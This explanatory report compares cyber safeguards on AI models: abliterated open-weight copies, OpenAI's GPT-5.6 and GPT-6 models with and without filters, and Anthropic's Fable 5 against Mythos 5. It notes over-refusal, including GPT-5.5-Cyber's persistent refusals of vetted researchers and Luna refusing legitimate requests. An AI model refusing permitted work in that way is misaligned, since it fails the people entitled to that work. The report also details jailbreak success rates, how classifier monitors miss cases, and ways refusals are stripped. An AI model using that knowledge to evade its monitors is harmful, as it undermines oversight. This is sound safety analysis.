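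The zeros in the official columns are themselves suspicious. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model's official documentation, gives the 31B 80.0% and the 26B 77.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Google had already trained the scored versions to follow instructions, so the scores already reflect any general loss of ability from safety training. Models that good at programming should not fail all 200 control runs. Something about the way David and Gervais ran them probably interfered.

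The controls are also a small sample, with only eight standard coding tasks. The task-by-task test gave a probability of 0.25 for the 31B gap. By the same arithmetic as before, that means three tasks account for the whole gap (2 ÷ 2³ = 0.25), so the copy must have passed those three on all five attempts and never passed the other five tasks. The sanity checks support the same conclusion, though, and the choice of tasks does not easily explain the official models' complete failure.

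### The software between model and tools

An agent's model only writes text. A separate program, the controller, reads that text, runs the tool the model asked for and returns the result. In their pilot runs, David and Gervais used a strict controller, and the official models mostly failed by listing files repeatedly or writing tool calls in the wrong format. They then built a "repair" controller that eliminated these failures and used it for the main experiment, with the same tasks and success checks.

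To measure the controller's effect, they ran the 31B pair with both controllers on ten of the tasks, with 50 runs for each combination. With the strict controller, all 50 of the official model's runs ended in tool failures, and its average grounding score was 0.20. With the repair controller, none of its runs did, and the score rose to 3.36. This change was larger than any gap between an official model and its copy in the main results, and it came entirely from the software around the model. Someone who saw only the strict runs might have concluded that safety training had left Gemma unable to analyse code.

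The copy hardly needed the repairs, since only one of its 50 runs with the strict controller ended in a tool failure. It succeeded in five runs with the strict controller and ten with the repair controller, while the official model never succeeded with either. Malformed tool calls therefore explain much of the official model's trouble with the strict controller, but they don't explain why it kept naming the wrong function once its calls worked.

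### An altered copy is an imperfect control

The ideal comparison would use one model trained twice, with the safety training as the only difference. An altered copy is a weaker comparison because the alteration can change other things, as it did with Llama. If David and Gervais had tested only one model, their result would have depended on which they chose, since less restriction looked like an advantage with Gemma and a serious disadvantage with Llama.

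Fafuła (2026) tested for such side effects directly in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. "Abliteration" is a common name for one way of removing refusals. He had the official Gemma 4 26B and an altered copy from a different maker predict whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall. The official model never refused, but the copy still predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often on identical evidence. An altered Qwen model also became more optimistic, by 7.4 points, and more confident, whereas the Gemma copy became slightly less confident.

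The Gemma copy also had a fault unrelated to the alteration. Its outdated chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the form a model expects, garbled its instructions. Fafuła threw out that run and repeated it with the official template. An earlier pilot had compared two copies compressed with different software, and its main finding disappeared in the cleaner experiment.

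Problems of this kind could have affected the security study, where different people packaged the files for the official 26B model and its copy. Blaming the gap on a template or compression fault would be a guess. But in Fafuła's experiment the official 26B model gave correctly structured answers in all 5,400 decisions, so it can follow a strict format when the set-up suits it. David and Gervais themselves treat the copies as probes, not clean experimental controls.

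### Telling the agent that it has permission

David and Gervais also told the official 31B model that the work was local, authorised and defensive. It then succeeded in none of 150 runs, compared with one success without the statement, and its grounding score rose only from 3.27 to 3.36. They tried three other wordings on ten of the tasks, with 50 runs each, and none of those runs succeeded.

In chat, the students' statements of authorisation were associated with more refusals. Here they made no difference, as one would expect of a model that wasn't refusing anyway. Permission can remove reluctance, but it can't help a model identify the right function. We can therefore infer little from this result about agents that do refuse. Testing whether the statements affect those agents would require tasks that the model declines by default, with the statement included in half the runs.

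It would also matter who makes the statement, because an agent can't check a line in its prompt, just as a chatbot can't check a user's claim. Siu and colleagues used office tasks in which the surrounding software confirmed permission instead. Each scenario had two versions that differed in one field, such as whether the software had verified a memo's author, and the model had to act in one version and decline in the other. Without any information from the software, the two versions were identical, and the models got both right in 5.8% of pairs, by chance. With verified sources and a list of permitted actions, they got both right in 49%.

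Siu and colleagues calculated that the figure would rise only to 63% if the software also blocked every unauthorised action, because blocking wrong actions can't supply those the model failed to take. Many real agents don't even get information about what the user is allowed to do. The researchers examined four open-source programs that connect models to chat apps and tools, and none provided it.

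### Small models and larger ones

An intruder can download an altered copy as easily as a researcher can, but these copies would have given an intruder little help. The best of them succeeded in one run out of seven on small programs with known flaws, and it never triggered a flaw.

That last step is hard for small models in general. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) covers twelve set-ups of open-weight models on ten tasks from the CyberGym benchmark, where an agent has to build an input that triggers a known flaw. In almost every run, the agent identified the vulnerable function and the missing check, but only in some runs could it turn that analysis into an input with every byte correct. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved none of the tasks that separated strong set-ups from weak ones. The agents that recovered from a failed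 attempt had inspected their own output.

Much larger open-weight models do better. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, solved 29.6% of CyberGym tasks when given an hour for each, and that GLM 5.2, another large model, solved 43.3%. A version of the same Qwen model with extra training in security work solved 58.1%. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues found that the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash refused nothing and solved 86.4% of the puzzles. It did so by making many more tool calls than GPT-5.5, averaging about 145 per run compared with 21. With a spending limit of $0.80 per run instead of $2.10, its score would have been 76.1%.

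The low scores in the paired study therefore don't set an upper bound on what open-weight models can do. They also limit what the study can show about safety training. Refusals caused by that training would be most likely on the proof-of-trigger tasks, which come closest to writing an exploit. All eight models scored zero on these tasks, and a model that cannot do a task gets the same score whether or not it would refuse. If a larger model can write the trigger, its official version and a less restricted copy could differ on these tasks in ways that these pairs could not show.

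## GPT-5.6 with its filters on, with them off, and retrained to refuse less

GPT-5.6 Sol can write working exploits, so its refusals can be seen in tests that the small open-weight models could not pass. On August 10, 2026, OpenAI published completion rates for three setups on the same set of advanced requests: Sol with its usual filters, Sol without them, and a version of Sol that the company had retrained to refuse less. The first two setups use the same model, so any difference in their rates comes from the filters or chance.

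### One set of requests, four set-ups

OpenAI's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate is the share of requests for advanced offensive techniques that a model answers. These techniques include chaining exploits, getting past a login, and gaining more permissions on a machine than one's account allows. OpenAI ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

Three of the four set-ups are open only to members of Daybreak, the programme for verified defenders. Its Daybreak Blue tier offers general models such as Sol with the system-level cyber filters removed. Daybreak Red offers two models trained specially for security work, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

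| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary account, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, filters off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a complete program that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the program, and the other three set-ups did not. Even with the filters on, Sol wrote the refusal itself, with no sign of a filter block.

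GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused the Mac request, although OpenAI had made the model for vetted security professionals. Researchers who used it complained of persistent refusals, and OpenAI presents the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% as its response to those complaints.

### The two layers in numbers

With the filters off, only the model itself can decline. Sol completed 2.0% of the requests in that set-up, so its refusal rate r was about 0.98. Putting that into the two-layer formula with the filters on gives

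0.015 = (1 − 0.98)(1 − b), so b = 0.25

Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol's training would lead it to refuse 980. The filters would block five of the remaining 20, and Sol would answer the other 15.

That estimate of a quarter is shaky because Sol completed so few requests even with the filters off. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set. If it ran each request once, the smallest set that fits all four percentages has 199 requests, of which Sol would have completed three with the filters on and four with them off, a difference of one request. The real set may be much larger, but even with 1,000 requests the difference would be only about five.

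Refusals and any remaining blocks together stopped 5% of requests to GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the formula can only put the model's own refusal rate at 5% or less, down from 98% for Sol. That drop is too large to plausibly be sampling error.

OpenAI did not publish a result for GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol's ordinary filters on. That test would show how much the filters can stop when the trained refusals are gone, roughly as they are after a successful jailbreak. The GPT-5.6 monitor's 80.6% recall on hard cyber cases allows a crude estimate. If its recall were the same here, the system would complete about 18% of the requests (0.95 × 0.194), about twelve times Sol's 1.5%. The real figure could be much lower, because openly offensive requests should be easier to catch than the borderline cases in the recall test. It could also be higher if the jailbreak got past the monitor too.

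### Milder requests

The filters matter far more on requests that Sol doesn't itself refuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Sol's more capable successor, reports completion rates for two milder kinds of work. The last two columns here show the same formula applied to those rates.

| Requests | Model | Filters on | Daybreak Blue | Declined by the model (r) | Blocked from the rest (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
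| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% | 10% | 94% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% | 8% | 97% |
| Cyber red-teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% | 34% | 88% |
| Cyber red-teaming | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% | 23% | 90% |
| Advanced requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% | 98% | 25% |

Red-teaming means attacking an organisation's systems, with its permission, to test them. The arithmetic assumes that Daybreak Blue changes only the filters and that every incomplete task was a refusal. Some were probably poor or partial answers, so r may be a little too high.

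This pattern arises because OpenAI made the filters stricter than the trained refusals. Nearly all the advanced requests exceed both limits, so the model usually refuses them with or without the filters, and removing the filters changes almost nothing. Proof-of-concept requests usually exceed only the filters' limit, so the filters block requests that the model would help with. Removing the filters multiplies Sol's completions of these requests by 18.

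Those blocks also affect defenders. The hospital technician would get her proof of concept from Sol about one time in twenty if she asked from an ordinary account and her request was typical of the set. Daybreak Blue raised both models' completion of vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching to 100%, so a verified defender doing that work should rarely be blocked.

### Why a completion is not a harm

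The completion rate counts answers whether or not they work. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known flaws, a model receives the vulnerable software and an input that triggers the flaw, and must write an exploit that runs code on a guarded target. Sol's best result in OpenAI's tests was 30.3%.

Working exploits can also help defenders. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI also reports finding more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or central component, of a widely used operating system that it doesn't name. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that outsiders can check the Chrome fix but can't see the disclosure process for the kernel flaws.

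A low completion rate can understate the risk. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who split a harmful project into permissible steps and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products. A test that grades requests one at a time would count each completed step as harmless.

### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 sets out the policy behind Sol's refusals. The policy permits security education, debugging, automating a company's own security operations, and finding flaws in code when a person leads the work. It forbids openly malicious projects, such as building advanced malware and spreading it indiscriminately. It also forbids some high-risk dual-use work, including long-running vulnerability research by agents and chained exploits against other people's live systems.

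This emphasis on autonomy comes from the disasters OpenAI wants to prevent. The card names three:

- an intrusion into industrial control systems
- a self-spreading exploit for widely used software
- a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks

OpenAI argues that criminal groups and mid-tier states currently lack the skill, staff or money for such operations, and that an agent that can work continuously could make up for some of this. The company also wants to stop small, moderately skilled groups from attacking many poorly defended systems at once. It allows the milder dual-use work because, as of July, it judged its models better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended targets, which would mean broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

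To check the trained refusals, OpenAI tested the models without filters. Sol scored 0.981 on examples from production data and 0.998 on synthetic ones, up from 0.928 and 0.975 for GPT-5.5. The scale runs from 0 for clearly disallowed behaviour to 1 for safe and allowed behaviour, according to OpenAI's Astra card. Like recall, these scores need to be read alongside a measure of over-refusal, which the July card gives for biology but not for cybersecurity.

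High scores on those examples also don't mean that the refusals hold up under attack. Sol scored only 59% on the cyber jailbreaks, but OpenAI built those prompts to defeat its earlier models, so they exaggerate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

The filters, the next layer, use classifiers that OpenAI trains separately on each model's internal activity, because models represent the same content differently. In the two-stage monitor, a flag from any first-stage classifier sends the message to the reasoning model. On a deliberately difficult cybersecurity set of borderline production traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples, the monitor's recall was 80.6%, meaning it missed about one in five of the cases it should have flagged. On the equivalent biology set, recall was 94.8%, or about one in twenty missed.

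According to the same card, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor performed comparably to GPT-5.5's, so the extra blocking probably comes from the new classifiers on internal activity, stricter thresholds, or both. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate work. OpenAI lets people using ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, retry a prompt on a less capable model, a form of fallback that the user chooses.

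Account enforcement is meant to catch misuse that single conversations don't reveal. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account for repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale, even if each attempt looks like ordinary dual-use work. Developers who build products on the models can attach an optional identifier to each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. Without the identifier, OpenAI has to choose between acting against the whole product and not acting.

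In every round of its testing, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of cyber request. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks reported and committed to further tests. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the exact policy and see the classifiers' outputs as they worked.

### Willingness and skill

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and to be better at certain security tasks. The completion rate measures the change in refusals. To measure the change in skill, OpenAI compared the model with Sol on four tests, and the results were mixed.

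| Test | Task | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs code | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Internal test of new flaws | Find unknown flaws in current open-source software, prove them and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Vulnerability discovery and report writing | Find flaws in a codebase, write a proof of concept and a detailed report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
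| ExploitBench, 300 turns | Develop a V8 flaw into a full exploit, with more protections in place and less information | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The two losses may not mean that retraining damaged the model's hacking skill. OpenAI attributes the lower report-writing result to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol, so it may need more turns to finish.

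GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead in finding new flaws is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI ran Sol through Daybreak Blue, which leaves the trained refusals in place. If Sol refused to write some of the exploits, part of the lead came from GPT-5.6-Cyber refusing less. OpenAI credits the specialised training but gives no count of refusals. Refusals can't have held Sol back much on ExploitBench, since it won that test.

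The Next Web reads the release as mainly a change in compliance rather than raw intelligence, and the tests support that. The drop in refusals from 98% to 5% or less is a far clearer result than two wins and two losses. But this comparison, like the one between Gemma and its altered copies, can't show how reducing refusals alone would affect skill, because one round of training changed several things at once.

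OpenAI gives Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber the same cybersecurity rating, "High", which is one level below "Critical". The ratings match because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines these levels, rates what a model is able to do. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, whose release it then delayed. The framework's focus on capability also explains why OpenAI released a model trained to refuse less three days after that announcement.

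The rating is a poor guide to how much a model could still be misused. Sol on an ordinary account and GPT-5.6-Cyber have the same rating, but Sol completes 1.5% of the advanced requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95%. Most of the protection against misuse of GPT-5.6-Cyber comes from restricting who can use it.

### The conditions for Daybreak users

OpenAI also calls Daybreak access Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity and apply, while organisations apply for their teams. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Teams can request Red if their authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming. OpenAI restricts access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk.

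The identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations apply to both tiers. The hardware security key became compulsory for individual accounts on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI moves individuals back to ordinary access if they don't turn on its advanced account protection. Account security doesn't stop a verified user who turns malicious, so OpenAI relies on monitoring and enforcement in those cases.

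OpenAI recommends but does not require some of the measures aimed at the model's own mistakes. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers to turn off Codex's full-access mode and use auto-review, in which a separate check examines actions that need elevated permissions and can stop destructive ones. It also recommends human oversight for riskier work and a written scope stating which systems and actions the user has authorised.

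OpenAI does not explain whether its filters still block any cyber requests from verified users in Blue or Red. The July system card describes trusted access as a narrow loosening that keeps monitoring, enforcement and some blocks in place. The August announcement describes Blue as removing the system-level guardrails altogether, though monitoring continues.

People can also get access without applying. Axios reported that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build the models into security products and use them in work for clients. In those cases OpenAI has vetted the company, which presumably takes on much of the control over individual users.

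### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later. The strongest evidence for the rating came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. According to OpenAI, Astra had to break into a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel through previously unknown flaws. It took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. In the kernel test, it found flaws and used them to gain full control from an ordinary account, all within 12 hours.

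Astra far outscored Sol in Irregular's challenges, but it made no successful attack on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results show that "hardened" covers a wide range. They don't refute the rating, because the two groups tested different systems and OpenAI's definition requires success against many well-defended systems, not all.

Astra weakened the July argument for broad access, which depended on models being better at fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended targets. OpenAI still released Astra to the public, but with more restrictions. It first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

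Astra's safeguards build on those of GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained Astra on simulated agent tasks based on real cyber traffic to teach it to act safely as well as answer safely. For suspicious accounts, OpenAI combines the stricter refusal boundary with monitoring that uses more context from across conversations. A separate monitor checks whether Astra is exceeding the user's instructions and can pause or end its work. Because this monitor runs while Astra is working, Astra can take a harmful action before the monitor stops it.

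OpenAI's published scores for the models alone, without filters, show where training changed their behaviour.

| Model | Safety score, production chat | Safety score, realistic agent tasks | Cyber jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.928 | 0.963 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.985 | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.970 | 0.997 | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.957 | 0.984 | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.951 | 0.987 | 87.5% |

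Sol's 0.983 differs slightly from the July figure, possibly because OpenAI sometimes retests later versions of a model. Astra improved most on jailbreaks and did a little worse on production chat. The jailbreak prompts were aimed at older models, which favours the newer ones in this comparison. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra did not simply learn to recognise familiar attacks.

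GPT-6 Sol and Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI rates as High. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's good results on a separate set of multi-turn jailbreaks may come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones. This could also explain Luna's 87.5% result.

The full system also did better in jailbreak testing than GPT-5.6. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which required it to work broadly and leave the model's skill intact. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and added protections against them.

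Daybreak Blue still leaves most of the trained limits in place. With Blue access, Astra fully completed 3.5% of the advanced requests, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists further tests for Critical cyber capability. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides outside evidence of the model's skill. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review. With the cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

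Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The network had no security team watching it, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. These results show what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, but not how hard that would be.

A test in biology shows how much can depend on filters when training falls short. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of the model, with its biological classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier models tested the same way had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Every version with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout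 the assessment, so tests of the finished product alone would not have revealed the fault.

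## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same model with and without filters

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they have the same skills and the same trained refusals. Fable 5 adds classifiers that detect cybersecurity, biology and a few other risky subjects, and Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers.

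Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with and without filters, their release is close to a controlled experiment. A difference between them on a security task almost certainly comes from the filters or from chance, whereas the altered Gemma copies and GPT-5.6-Cyber differed from their originals in several ways at once. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without filters, but Sol itself refused nearly all the advanced requests, so the filters had little left to block. Mythos 5 writes working exploits when tested, which makes the filters' effect much easier to see. However, Anthropic ran most of its security tests on Mythos 5 alone, so readers have to infer some of Fable 5's results.

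### How the filter works

Anthropic's cyber filter has the same two-stage design as *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe checks all traffic, and a larger classifier checks whatever the probe flags. The two results together determine whether the system stops Fable 5 from answering. If it does, the request normally goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges and reworked them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most. It then kept adding attacks generated by automated red-teaming programs. It focused mostly on long agent tasks, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

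### Scores on hacking tests

The scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in this table were measured without safeguards. The last column shows results with the filter on, when flagged requests stopped instead of falling back.

| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, set to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws triggered on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% | 0.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs crashed, with no hint about the flaw | 80.0% | 61.5% | Flagged |
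| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model could also corrupt memory in a useful way | 32.4% | 18.2% | Flagged |
| ExploitBench | Average steps completed towards a full exploit of V8, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 | Flagged in 407 of 410 runs |
| Firefox 147 | Runs that ended in a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

The zeros come from a chart in Anthropic's launch announcement, as interpreted in *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post by the cloud storage company Box. They measure the filter, and most users don't see this result because their flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, so the system card gives no separate scores.

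If so, the filter lowers performance by the difference between the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 columns. That difference is only 5.7 percentage points on CyberGym but much larger on the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 runs and Opus 4.8 in 22. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8 managed a partial exploit 68.8% of the time. The fallback therefore mostly removes the last step, which is turning a possibly exploitable crash into a working attack.

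Fable 5's remaining misuse potential is therefore roughly that of Opus 4.8, which has filters of its own. According to CyberScoop, they cut Opus 4.8's success on CyberGym from nearly 80% to 1%. An ordinary user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 presumably meets those filters too, since Anthropic tells people with a legitimate need for the blocked work to apply for verified access to that model. Someone who just asks would then get very little help. The 78.1% is closer to what a person could achieve by defeating Opus 4.8's safeguards as well.

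The switch to Opus 4.8 can also come many turns into a task. On ExploitBench, where a run could last 300 turns, the filter fired after 27 turns on average. The stronger model did all the work until then, but the system card doesn't report how many of the 16 steps it had completed. If those early turns produced anything useful, the user gets slightly more than Opus 4.8 alone would provide.

How much the filters block depends on what Mythos 5 can do against a whole network. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic reprints, found that Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. The network had weak security and nobody defending it, and the model started with a foothold inside. It did not complete an attack on a similar network with basic defences or on a simulated industrial control system. Anthropic added the filters even though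 it put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which is for models that still need people to run a large operation.

### Harmful requests with and without the filter

Anthropic also ran its general safety tests on both versions. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and hacking makes up only part of them.

| Model and setting | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
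|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, API | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, Claude app | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8, API | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Opus 4.8, Claude app | 98.79% | 0.49% |

On the API, where Anthropic added no system prompt, the filters made no measurable difference. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differed by 0.15 points, less than the margin of error on either figure. Moving Fable 5 to the Claude app, which has a system prompt with safety instructions, raised safe answers by about 1.6 points and refusals of harmless requests from almost none to one in 200. So a filter that stops nearly every exploit test can have no measurable effect on a broad safety score or on low over-refusal rates.

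A narrower test gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 61 malicious requests, such as building malware or spying on someone without consent, and 61 legitimate ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times without the filters.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
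| Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |

Mythos 5 was the most helpful of the three to legitimate users, but it complied with malicious requests about twice as often as Opus 4.8. If trained refusals had been its only safeguard, Mythos 5 would have been slightly less safe than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which was weaker at hacking.

Anthropic didn't run this test on Fable 5, because it wanted to measure the model's own refusals and a filter could intervene before the model had a chance to refuse. If the filter flagged all the malicious requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 would refuse roughly 95% of them, even without its own filters. Malicious users would then get a model that is less skilled than Fable 5 and more likely to refuse.

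### Attempts to get past the filter

None of the hacking scores involved an attempt to evade the safeguards. Anthropic measured evasion separately, using an automated attacker built on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker tried to get a target model to complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually do, so the attacker's failures reflect the safeguards and not the target model's lack of skill.

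The 57% matters as much as the 5%. Opus 4.8 was generally available, so an attacker who wanted help with this kind of task could use it directly. A stricter filter on Fable 5 would therefore reduce risk only for tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do, such as most of the Firefox exploits.

People had limited success too. In a public contest, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with filters very similar to Fable 5's, had no API access for automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an approach that had worked on an earlier version of the filters, and got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style filters to exploit a Firefox flaw.

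The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress on jailbreaks. Within hours it had one that got answers to single offensive cyber questions, and about two days later it could sometimes get an agent to take several harmful steps in a row. Before the launch, it couldn't reliably get the agent to complete a whole long task, and its testing was still under way.

Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says it aims to make a broad jailbreak slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone can use it at scale. It also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

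### Four categories of security work

In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists what the filter should and should not block. It categorizes skills by whether they are more useful to attackers or to defenders.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a penetration test | Block |
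| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw or analysing logs | Allow |

Installing the patch puts the hospital technician in the benign category, but her proof of concept is probably exploit development. The filter should block that, although Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do such work daily. Anthropic says it will block this category for ordinary users until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

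Some of the boundaries look hard to apply. Reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to see how it works) counts as benign, but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst who repairs a broken sample so that it will run in a closed environment is doing something close to both. Anthropic also admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as getting past antivirus software. It blocks these techniques because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage.

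Requests to find flaws are harder still for a filter to judge. The policy allows a search for flaws that other widely available models could find, but not for those that only Fable 5 could find. This makes sense as a way to limit risk, because defenders gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw that many tools can find. But the rule is awkward to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. As other companies' models improve, a request could also move from high-risk to low-risk without any change in Fable 5.

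### The safety margin

A classifier sometimes blocks harmless requests and sometimes lets harmful ones through, and its operator can choose which mistake it makes more often. Anthropic deliberately sets its filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

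Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above a cut-off. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. With a high cut-off, the filter misses 20 of those and blocks 50 harmless requests. With a lower cut-off, it misses only three but blocks 600 harmless requests. The lower cut-off therefore stops 17 more harmful requests and blocks 550 more harmless ones, or about 32 for each extra harmful request stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage one harmful answer could do. A company might reasonably choose the lower cut-off for a model that can turn a browser crash into a working exploit.

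False alarms are easier to accept when the system falls back to Opus 4.8 instead of blocking the request. The user still gets an answer, and for many questions it is only slightly worse than Fable 5's.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may unlock only the probably harmless requests that fall within the margin. Anthropic distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of them. It classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

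### Five per cent of sessions

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the cyber filter alone triggered in a smaller share of sessions.

Like the refusal rate on random conversations in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 5% figure is an average over all users, so it reveals almost nothing about security workers. The security company CovertSwarm wrote in *Claude Fable 5*, posted the day after the launch, that "[f]or anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." Box similarly warns that security teams are not a representative sample.

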